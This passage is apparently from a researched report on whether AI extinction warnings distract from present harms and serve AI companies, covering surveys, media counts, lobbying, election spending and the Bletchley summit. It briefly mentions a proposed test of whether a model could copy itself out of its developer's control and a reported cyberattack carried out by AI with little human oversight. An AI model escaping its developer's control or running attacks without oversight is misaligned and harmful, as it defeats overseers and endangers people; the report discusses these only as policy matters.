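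The experiments have limits. They measure what people think after reading five headlines, not after months of news. Participants could give every danger a high score, but an editor or minister who makes room for one subject may have to drop another. The control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings, so Hoes and Gilardi were probably measuring the effect of hearing the message again, not of hearing it for the first time. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the long-term debate "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", which is more cautious than the article's title. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also treats the result as evidence that the warnings do not simply distract individuals, and leaves open whether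 they divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

A much smaller survey, done as a project for a course on AI safety, had similar results. Friedrich (2023), in *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI*, asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in different orders. Those who thought about safety first were no less concerned about bias, and they supported policies against it somewhat more. Thinking about bias first did not reduce concern about safety either, which matters because critics of the extinction warnings could in principle distract people from safety. With 82 people, though, Friedrich could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

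### Which messages move people

Some campaigners who fear a catastrophe have also concluded that extinction is a poor subject for a public campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

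The survey tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. With this method, called maximum difference scaling, respondents have to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

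Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people do not seem to ignore every large-scale danger.

Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether hearing about extinction made people care less about jobs, so they did not test the distraction claim. Their ranking does suggest that extinction gets less of the public's attention than other concerns. It also supports a different complaint, that campaigners who lead with extinction waste a chance to win rules that both sides want. Trippenbach and colleagues more or less accept this, and hope that campaigns about jobs and children will create demand for safety testing, independent audits and liability, which could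 also reduce catastrophic risks.

The ranking is relative, so it does not measure how many people would sign anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

### News coverage and searches

The best count for testing the second version of the distraction claim comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used the AI model GPT-4o to identify the negative effects of AI each described. Of the 16,312 articles that described at least one, 7.2 per cent mentioned existential risks, 13.6 per cent privacy, 13.0 per cent discrimination or bias, and about a quarter economic risks, including job losses.

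Existential risk had a somewhat larger share in Europe, at 9.0 per cent, but it did not dominate anywhere. Environmental harm, which AI-ethics critics often raise, got only 1.9 per cent. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o often assigned different categories from the human coders, though many of its choices were plausible. A bigger problem is that Allaham and colleagues combined almost three years of coverage, so their totals cannot show whether articles on discrimination became scarcer in the weeks after the pause letter. The totals also give a front-page story the same weight as a brief mention.

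An analysis posted online in December 2023 looked at changes over time in policy, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI-ethics advocates, and grants. It also made a comparison to environmental campaigning. Häggström relies on this analysis, as do Swoboda and colleagues. Its author works in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

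Searches for most AI-ethics advocates and organisations stayed level or rose during and after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023. To separate the effect of the warnings from general excitement about AI, a statistical model accounted for overall interest in AI. When searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series normally varies, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for algorithmic bias rose by 0.2, though this estimate was compatible with no effect. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3.

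The author generally found no crowding out and named copyright as the possible exception. But the estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative (−0.1), with a margin of error that excluded zero. These estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which the author conceded was inaccurate.

Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, all gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the warnings. This doesn't settle whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms. Reporters wanted someone to answer the extinction statement, and these three were willing. They may have become better known for disputing extinction risk than for their work on discrimination or surveillance, which would be a kind of distraction.

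### Money and researchers

The same analysis found no sign that foundations had abandoned AI-ethics groups. The Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms but gave no timetable.

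Funding for present harms continued in 2023. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these grants may have been decided before the warnings had much influence. The figures also don't show what donors would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Whether extinction warnings draw researchers away from present harms is harder to measure. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that only 28, or 1.3 per cent, dealt with catastrophic risk. That small share suggests that the subject has not drawn most safety researchers away from other work, but the count probably understates its influence. The paper also found that abstracts usually name what a model does, such as producing a harmful output. A researcher could study that problem out of fear of extinction without mentioning the fear.

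The same paper also contains evidence for the critics. None of the 2,182 papers named Black communities. Researchers had documented harm to these communities in health, hiring and speech recognition, but mostly classed it as bias and published it as ethics research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) similarly describes safety and ethics as two largely parallel tracks. This separation could mean that the fields draw on different people and do not compete, or equally that young researchers have to choose one, which would give the better-funded field an advantage. Nobody has followed researchers' careers closely enough to tell.

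### Lawmakers' time

American lawmakers have not neglected present harms in favour of rogue AI. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the risks in 684 federal documents, both proposed and enacted, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
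|---|---|---|
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

More than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention loss of control, which makes the distraction argument look weak on loss of control alone. Including misuse, the other half of the Bletchley agenda, changes the comparison. Dangerous capabilities and mass harm each appear more often than discrimination, and much more often than the concentration of power. But lawmakers have long had reasons to worry about weapons and cyberattacks, so extinction warnings may not explain the difference. Hung and colleagues also looked at the period as a whole and did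 not test what caused the pattern.

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of 18 state AI committees and found that they consistently emphasised benefits over risks and discussed risks only briefly. Enthusiasm for AI seems more likely than fear of extinction to have distracted these committees from present harms.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) supports part of the critics' complaint. It found that safety and security was one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance, while surveillance, discrimination and other human harms remained under-addressed. But governments had concentrated on technical safeguards such as reliability and resistance to attack, so their neglect of human harms need not stem from concern about extinction.

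The critics' argument is stronger when applied to summits, where places and time are limited, so one subject can displace another even if it does not do so in the public mind. At Bletchley, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Even the 2023 analysis treats this as some evidence of crowding out.

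*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández et al., 2024) compared research on the harms of large AI models with the subjects of influential international governance initiatives. It found a "visibility gap" between documented harms and the mainly hypothetical problems that the initiatives discussed, and attributed the gap to private interests, geopolitics and the power to set agendas. None of the experiments on readers contradicts this, because a minister may follow a summit's agenda even if voters care more about jobs.

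Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally focuses on global dangers, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on local air pollution. The UK government had given a similar reason, that other bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies have comparable influence. It is less convincing if the scarce resource is the attention of heads of government and company leaders, who seldom attend technical meetings at the OECD.

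The critics' third premise is harder to defend. Rishi Sunak called the summit because of severe risks from frontier AI. Without those worries, the two days might have gone to something unrelated to AI rather than to a summit on discrimination. But once the summit was planned, officials could have given more of it to present harms, and their decision not to do so did displace discussion of those harms.

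### How each version stands

| Version | What the evidence supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Brief exposure to extinction warnings does not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and may increase it | The effect of months or years of warnings |
| Media coverage | Extinction took up a small share of reporting on AI's harms | Whether it displaced other stories in particular weeks, such as those after the open letters |
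| Money and talent | Major grants to AI-ethics groups continued in 2023, and some grew | What donors and young researchers would otherwise have chosen |
| Lawmakers' time | Little sign of displacement in US federal documents; real displacement within the Bletchley programme | Whether the choice of subjects at Bletchley delayed action on present harms elsewhere |

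## Whether extinction warnings serve AI companies

If extinction warnings drew attention away from other harms, AI companies might benefit. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement while selling the technology it warned about. AI-ethics critics, accelerationists and openness advocates all found this suspicious, and no other criticism of the warnings had such broad support.

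Critics disagreed about what the companies wanted. AI-ethics critics thought companies talked about extinction to make their products seem powerful, to help write the rules, and to avoid laws on what they were already doing. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that big technology firms used to promote their products and protect their position, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). On this view, governments should enforce existing laws and pass stricter ones now.

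Accelerationists and some openness advocates thought the companies wanted regulation that required licences smaller rivals could not afford, so they favoured less regulation. A senator who was sure that the companies were scaremongering would still not know from that alone whether to pass a bill or drop it.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The accelerationists' version of this argument came from economics. Bruce Yandle, who reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, found that many regulators already understood economics and that industry representatives were sometimes afraid of losing costly rules. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, an article he published in 1983 as executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such a law on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell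 alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content because a simple ban is easy to administer.

Businesses want protection from competition and technological change, but a politician can't easily defend a law on those grounds. A public worry such as drunkenness gives the politician a better reason, and the same law then moves money from bartenders to bootleggers. The bootleggers and the people worried about drunkenness need not conspire. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the idea "perhaps novel but crude".

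Marc Andreessen applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), a 7,000-word essay published on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. In the essay, the Baptists were people who sincerely believed in existential risk, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source competitors. Andreessen also counted many paid safety researchers and AI ethicists as bootleggers because, he argued, they earned a living from alarm. AI-ethics critics were making their own accusation of regulatory capture.

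Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually win, and gave the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as his example. He said reformers wanted to break up the banks that had been "too big to fail" in the financial crisis, but the big banks took over the reform and had since grown much larger. He offered no evidence that the law made them grow.

Andreessen also changed Yandle's theory by describing the Baptists as dupes who end up with nothing. Yandle wrote that both groups gain, because the bootleggers get customers and the Baptists get closed bars. If Yandle was right, a licensing law could both enrich OpenAI and make AI safer, and legislators would have to weigh the added safety against the loss of competition.

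Yandle's theory also applies to people who oppose regulation, because a rule that helps one business burdens another. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so he stood to lose from licences, just as OpenAI might gain from them. Alan Jacobs, who wrote critical notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, complained that Andreessen attacked other people's motives but never examined his own.

Andreessen accepted that questioning motives is not enough, and he argued separately that AI is not alive and so cannot want to kill anyone. He proposed that large companies and startups should build AI as fast as they could, with no government protection for the large companies and no regulatory barriers to open source. He renewed his criticism that October in his Techno-Optimist Manifesto.

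### The quarrel before Bletchley

In June 2023, Andrew Ng was puzzled by fears of extinction from AI. By the end of October, he had told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", and so were creating fear of extinction, which lobbyists then used to argue for damaging laws. He did not name the companies. In November, Ng (2023) wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* that he was arguing at two international meetings in San Francisco that governments should not outlaw open-source software or stifle its development.

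On 29 October, three days before the Bletchley summit, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wrote on X that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments for existential risk. Yann LeCun replied that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying" and were attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. He said Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving them ammunition. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, he argued that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet". LeCun did not use Yandle's terms, but his argument treats the executives as bootleggers and the scientists as Baptists.

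Two days later, Hassabis denied in a CNBC interview that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of what LeCun had written (NBC Chicago, *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*). He described three kinds of risk: present harms such as bias and misinformation, misuse by people with bad intentions, and a longer-term risk that very capable systems would be hard to control. He wanted to discuss regulation early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

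This explains why a sincere person might want rules, but it does not answer LeCun's worry about their effect. Hassabis described misuse as a matter of who has access to powerful systems. Any rule that limits access will fall hardest on developers who publish their models' weights, whatever the intent. DeepMind was also advising the UK government on its approach to AI at the time, so it had some of the influence that LeCun feared.

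LeCun had an interest too, since he worked for Meta, which gave its models away. He boasted that at least one big technology company was releasing its models and "not lying" about existential risk. As in the spring, he objected to limits on research but not to rules for products, and he particularly disliked limits based on the amount of computation used.

### What each version predicts

Nobody can observe a chief executive's motives, but there are records of companies' lobbying. The table shows how companies would be expected to act if each version of the charge were true, and how they would be expected to act if their warnings were sincere.

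| | Warnings are a way to escape law (AI-ethics critics) | Warnings are a way to shut out rivals (accelerationists) | Warnings are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules the companies request | Voluntary, vague or only for future systems | Licences and other costs that small rivals must also bear | Binding limits, starting with the most capable models |
| Response to laws on current products | Resistance | Support, if rivals suffer more | No clear prediction |
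| Treatment of small and open developers | No clear prediction | Opposition to exemptions | Exemptions, unless their models are dangerous |
| Response when a strict law is close to passing | Opposition | Support | Support |

A company can also behave differently in different capitals or change its mind. OpenAI did both.

### Altman in the Senate

Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement came out. When a senator asked for specific reforms, he proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of developers who broke safety standards. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model would have to pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself out of its developer's control.

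Accelerationists accused the companies of wanting just such an agency. Later in the hearing, however, Altman warned that it could create burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, although they would still have to comply with some rules. This counts against the accelerationists' version, because a company trying to build a cartel has no reason to request lighter rules for smaller rivals unless it expects Congress to ignore the request.

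Others at the Senate hearing raised the danger of regulatory capture independently of Silicon Valley investors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, supported an agency but warned that heavy requirements might only "keep out the little players". He also told the senators that Altman's fears seemed sincere. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they supervise, and suggested letting people who had been harmed sue AI companies instead. Christina Montgomery of IBM also opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, so the companies testifying did not agree with each other.

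One exchange better supported the AI-ethics critics' case. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), not for what models could already do. The strictest rule he proposed would therefore not have applied to ChatGPT.

### OpenAI in Brussels

The European Union was meanwhile preparing the AI Act, which would apply to existing systems. Developers of "high-risk" systems would have to meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to find out what OpenAI had told European officials about the law.

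Three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the European Commission's record, they worried that the proposed AI Act would treat general-purpose AI as high-risk. In September, OpenAI argued in a seven-page paper sent to officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The company asked lawmakers to scrap an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions that a person would then check.

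OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it dropped the disputed amendment. It gave developers of foundation models (powerful systems trained on large amounts of data) a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had supported making foundation models a separate category. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thought OpenAI was asking politicians to "trust us to self-regulate" while publicly calling for regulation.

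Perrigo's documents are good evidence that OpenAI resisted binding law on its current products, as AI-ethics critics would expect, but much weaker evidence that it did so by warning of extinction. The first meeting and the paper came before the release of ChatGPT and well before the extinction statement. In Perrigo's account, OpenAI cited its existing safeguards, and its staff raised safety again at a meeting in March 2023, when they demonstrated ChatGPT's protections. He reports no argument about human extinction. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on developers of general-purpose AI, so OpenAI may not be solely responsible for the result.

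In May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. Within the same few weeks, he had also asked Washington to introduce licences for AI. The two positions are compatible if he wanted strict rules for future systems and light ones for present systems, which is close to what AI-ethics critics suspected.

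### The warnings fade

Altman's enthusiasm for licences had faded by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. He praised American innovation and advised the country to keep doing what had worked. Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his first appearance. In 2024, OpenAI had also joined Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk.

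Altman's public statements about extinction also changed. In February 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI company to promote until he helped found OpenAI later that year, so it is hard to believe that he invented the fear to sell products. His September 2024 essay about the future of AI did not mention extinction. He may have changed his mind, or the warnings may have become inconvenient once governments started to act on them.

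Other executives with much to gain from AI never issued such warnings. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving soon. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training AI, compared AI to a microwave oven. Both would have had good reason to spread fear of extinction if it were a reliable way to sell AI.

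### The election money

By early 2026, AI companies and their investors were funding opposing election campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network's backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that the network wanted to stop states from regulating AI and to punish lawmakers who tried. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, part of a rival network that supports candidates who favour regulation.

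Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and individuals including Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had given more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups by September 2026. This figure combines money from both sides of the regulation debate, so it does not measure how much the industry spent against regulation.

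The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI. He lost his Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept, and *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarised the figures. Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races, although it reported $34 million in hand. It had also moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

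The spending had mixed results. Most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate on whom they had spent the most. Public First called this a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First had an incentive to read the result that way, and Republicans may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

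In 2023 Andreessen warned that the heads of leading AI companies would use regulation to crush startups. Two years later his firm and OpenAI's president were funding the same campaign against state regulation, which is awkward for his theory. Anthropic's donations fit the theory better, since a leading company was paying to elect people who wanted more rules. But a company that sincerely feared its own technology would support the same candidates. Distinguishing these motives would require examining the rules Anthropic wants, especially whether they spare small developers and whether they would cost Anthropic more than its rivals.

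Campaign funding is evidence against the claim by AI-ethics critics that companies warned of extinction to keep regulators away. If the claim were right, the company that warned most loudly should have funded the campaign against regulation. That company, Anthropic, funded the side favoring regulation, while Andreessen, who thinks the danger is imaginary, helped fund the campaign against it. OpenAI comes closest to what these critics described, but by the time of the campaign it was saying much less about extinction.

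AI companies can also oppose state laws while supporting a federal one. A large company might well prefer a single national system that it helped design to fifty sets of state rules that it had no part in designing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) reported that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all lobbying for regulation, and that critics again feared regulatory capture, this time through the cost of certification.

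### People with nothing to sell

In October 2023, Hinton wrote in reply to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the idea of a big-tech conspiracy. Bengio worked at a university, and the pause letter's signers included retired academics and law professors, few of whom could expect to profit from a licensing scheme.

This is a good reply to Ng's claim that companies were creating the fear. It does not refute LeCun, who told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to protect their business, because companies can profit from beliefs they did not invent. LeCun's version is therefore more plausible than Ng's, but it gives less reason to dismiss the warnings, since it allows that the people who issue them may be honest and well informed.

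An executive who stands to gain from extinction warnings may still be right, just as a disease may be dangerous even though a drug company profits when people believe it is. A conflict of interest is a reason to trust someone less on matters that outsiders cannot check, such as the abilities of an unreleased model, but it has no bearing on an argument that anyone can examine. The same caution should apply to critics who worked for Meta or invested in startups.

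LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, and LeCun accused companies such as Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would hurt open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. The accusation concerns both Anthropic's motives and the quality of its evidence. Security researchers can investigate how much of the attack was carried out by AI even if Anthropic's motives for reporting it remain in dispute.

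## Critics at the Bletchley summit, autumn 2023

Most criticism of the Bletchley summit concerned its subject and its guest list. By mid-October, Rishi Sunak was pressing other countries to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). Officials planned to invite only a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society representatives, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about regulatory capture, but the largest protest came from organisations that did not build AI.

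### The letter of 30 October

More than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners wrote to Sunak two days before the summit and called it "a missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated the letter: the TUC, a federation of 48 trade unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online. The TUC published the text.

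The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, the AI Now Institute, and American, European and international union federations. Mozilla also signed, and published a separate statement defending open models that week. Some signatories had recently advised the British government. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* named Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had led the advisory board of its data ethics centre until ministers disbanded the board that September.

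The signatories objected that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They called it "a closed door event", too concerned with "remote" existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted ministers to think about people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm, or whose postcode counts against them when they apply for a loan. They also mentioned biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and the artists and small businesses that large technology companies were squeezing out.

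They made the modest request that the people most exposed to these harms have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not propose a law or ask the government to drop its plans for testing frontier models. They also argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Because the request was so general, unions, human rights groups and a software company could all support it, but a minister could also agree with it and change very little.

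Sunak had already given a partial answer in a speech on 26 October. According to Computer Weekly, he said people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk, but its consequences would be serious enough to justify attention. He also refused to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That question is reasonable for future models, but it is a poor answer to someone just dismissed by an algorithm, because researchers had studied such systems for years.

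### The AI Fringe

CSIS reported that most of the civil society groups in London for the summit were not on its guest list and met at the British Library instead. The library hosted part of the AI Fringe, a series of events in London and around the UK from 30 October to 3 November. According to Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, the letter's coordinators also spoke at an AI and Society Forum at the Wellcome Collection on 31 October.

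The organisers described the AI Fringe as a complement to the summit, not a protest against it. Their partners included the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla, as well as Google DeepMind, Accenture and Barclays. Their later report gave academics, civil society and industry a section each. Civil society groups wanted new legislation, and thought the AI Safety Institute should study AI in places such as hospitals and government offices, since many risks appear only in use. The industry section, edited by the AI company Faculty, criticised debate about exceptional future scenarios for "drawing attention away from AI's immediate and tangible impacts". It recommended addressing public concerns about these impacts in order to "continue promoting AI adoption", so the distraction argument could support selling more AI as well as regulating it.

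Connected by Data also organised a People's Panel of 11 members of the public, who spent four days attending Fringe sessions, questioning experts and trying out AI tools. Their seven recommendations included a global governing body with citizens on it, retraining partly funded by employers, and a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when something went wrong. The organisers acknowledged that 11 people cannot represent a country, but the panel showed that people who knew little about AI could produce specific proposals within a week, which weakens any case for leaving the subject to experts.

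### Kak's speech and the insiders' statement

A few critics attended the summit at Bletchley Park. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute addressed government leaders and company executives on the second day. Her institute published the speech as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023).

Kak objected to the assumption, which she had heard throughout the summit, that AI would inevitably become more capable as developers built larger systems. Larger systems need more chips, cloud computing and data, and a handful of companies control all three. She named Nvidia, which had a near monopoly on the chips, and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If governments take growth in scale for granted, they also accept that these companies will become more dominant. Kak thought their dominance would be bad for innovation, national security and above all democracy. She also noted that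 financial regulators in Washington and London had warned about relying on so few suppliers.

Sunak had just announced the companies' voluntary agreement on testing. Kak, a leading critic of the summit, welcomed independent tests but said the agreement would be "fragile" until lawmakers made it binding. She wanted developers to show that they had dealt with the risks and complied with existing law before they could release a system widely. Summit participants discussed a similar burden of proof but did not adopt it.

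Kak complained that there were "woefully few" civil society voices in the room. Twelve of these participants (seven organisations and five individuals) issued a joint statement, AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, and then to require independent testing, make companies liable for harm and give regulators power to impose penalties. They also asked for research that was free of industry influence and examined AI where people used it.

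One of the twelve was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Other people worried about such risks were also looking for common ground. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the quarrel was "starting to melt away", according to Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*. He thought people who feared a loss of control had realised that to get safety standards they needed allies among those warning about immediate harms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed the summit's declaration but warned that attention to frontier AI "must not detract" from work on fairness and human rights, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*.

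### The same complaint from industry's side

In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, Daniel Castro, head of the Center for Data Innovation, also called the summit a "missed opportunity", but he meant that the United States had missed a chance to win support for its own technical standards. He feared that governments had lent legitimacy to the idea of existential risk, and that this would discourage them from funding and adopting AI. He pointed out that world leaders had held no comparable summit on using AI to improve health or education, and hoped the next hosts would consider ways to speed up adoption.

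Castro's think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and has corporate, charitable and individual supporters, according to its *About the Center* page. The current list on ITIF's *Our Supporters* page includes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, though the donors in 2023 may have been different. These companies would gain from faster AI adoption, which is a reason to read Castro's forecasts with care. But the list also includes Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the extinction statement, so the donors do not all share Castro's view of the danger.

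In June, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" to spend all of it debating extinction (Mollman, 2023). Shortly before the summit, he told Bloomberg that he hoped the "doomer, X-risk, 'Terminator'-scenario discourse" would not dominate it, and promised to steer the conversation towards "practical, near-term harms".

An AI-ethics critic could have said the same, but Gomez had different harms in mind. He worried about chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's supervision and about large numbers of fake accounts on social media, which he wanted platforms to counter by verifying that their users were human. He saw "real room for regulation", which separates him from accelerationists, but he did not describe the concentration of power as a danger. His company, Cohere, sells AI to businesses and had recently received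 investment from Nvidia, one of the companies Kak criticised and one that governments might well have targeted first if they had acted on Kak's speech.

Felipe Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, thought the summit and a new US executive order resulted from a successful lobbying campaign by the largest AI companies. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety*, he argued that new companies would now need government approval before releasing a product. In Britain, at least, they would not need approval, because testing was voluntary. His objection would have been much stronger against a licensing law.

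### Harris widens "existential"

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave the critics their most prominent support in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, while delegates were meeting at Bletchley. The White House published the speech as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Harris began with cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons. She said people called these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence, and that they demanded global action. She then turned to threats already doing harm that "to many people, also feel existential". Her examples included an older man who loses his health cover, a woman whose partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She also asked whether a flood of false information was not existential for democracy.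 She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

Harris accepted the ethics argument that present harms belonged at the centre of AI safety, but she did not call extinction a distraction or doubt that the larger threats were real. CSIS described her speech as a more diplomatic version of what many of the summit's critics were already arguing.

Harris's speech probably reflected priorities that the Biden administration already shared with some of the critics, rather than a change of mind that week. The administration had published its AI Bill of Rights the year before, and Harris said that she and the president had consulted civil rights activists before generative AI became widely known.

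The day after Harris's speech, Kak told the summit that, as Harris had said, denying an elderly person health cover was an existential risk. Castro quoted only the speech's passage about "the very existence of humanity", leaving out everything after it, and concluded that Harris had endorsed the fear of extinction without reservation.

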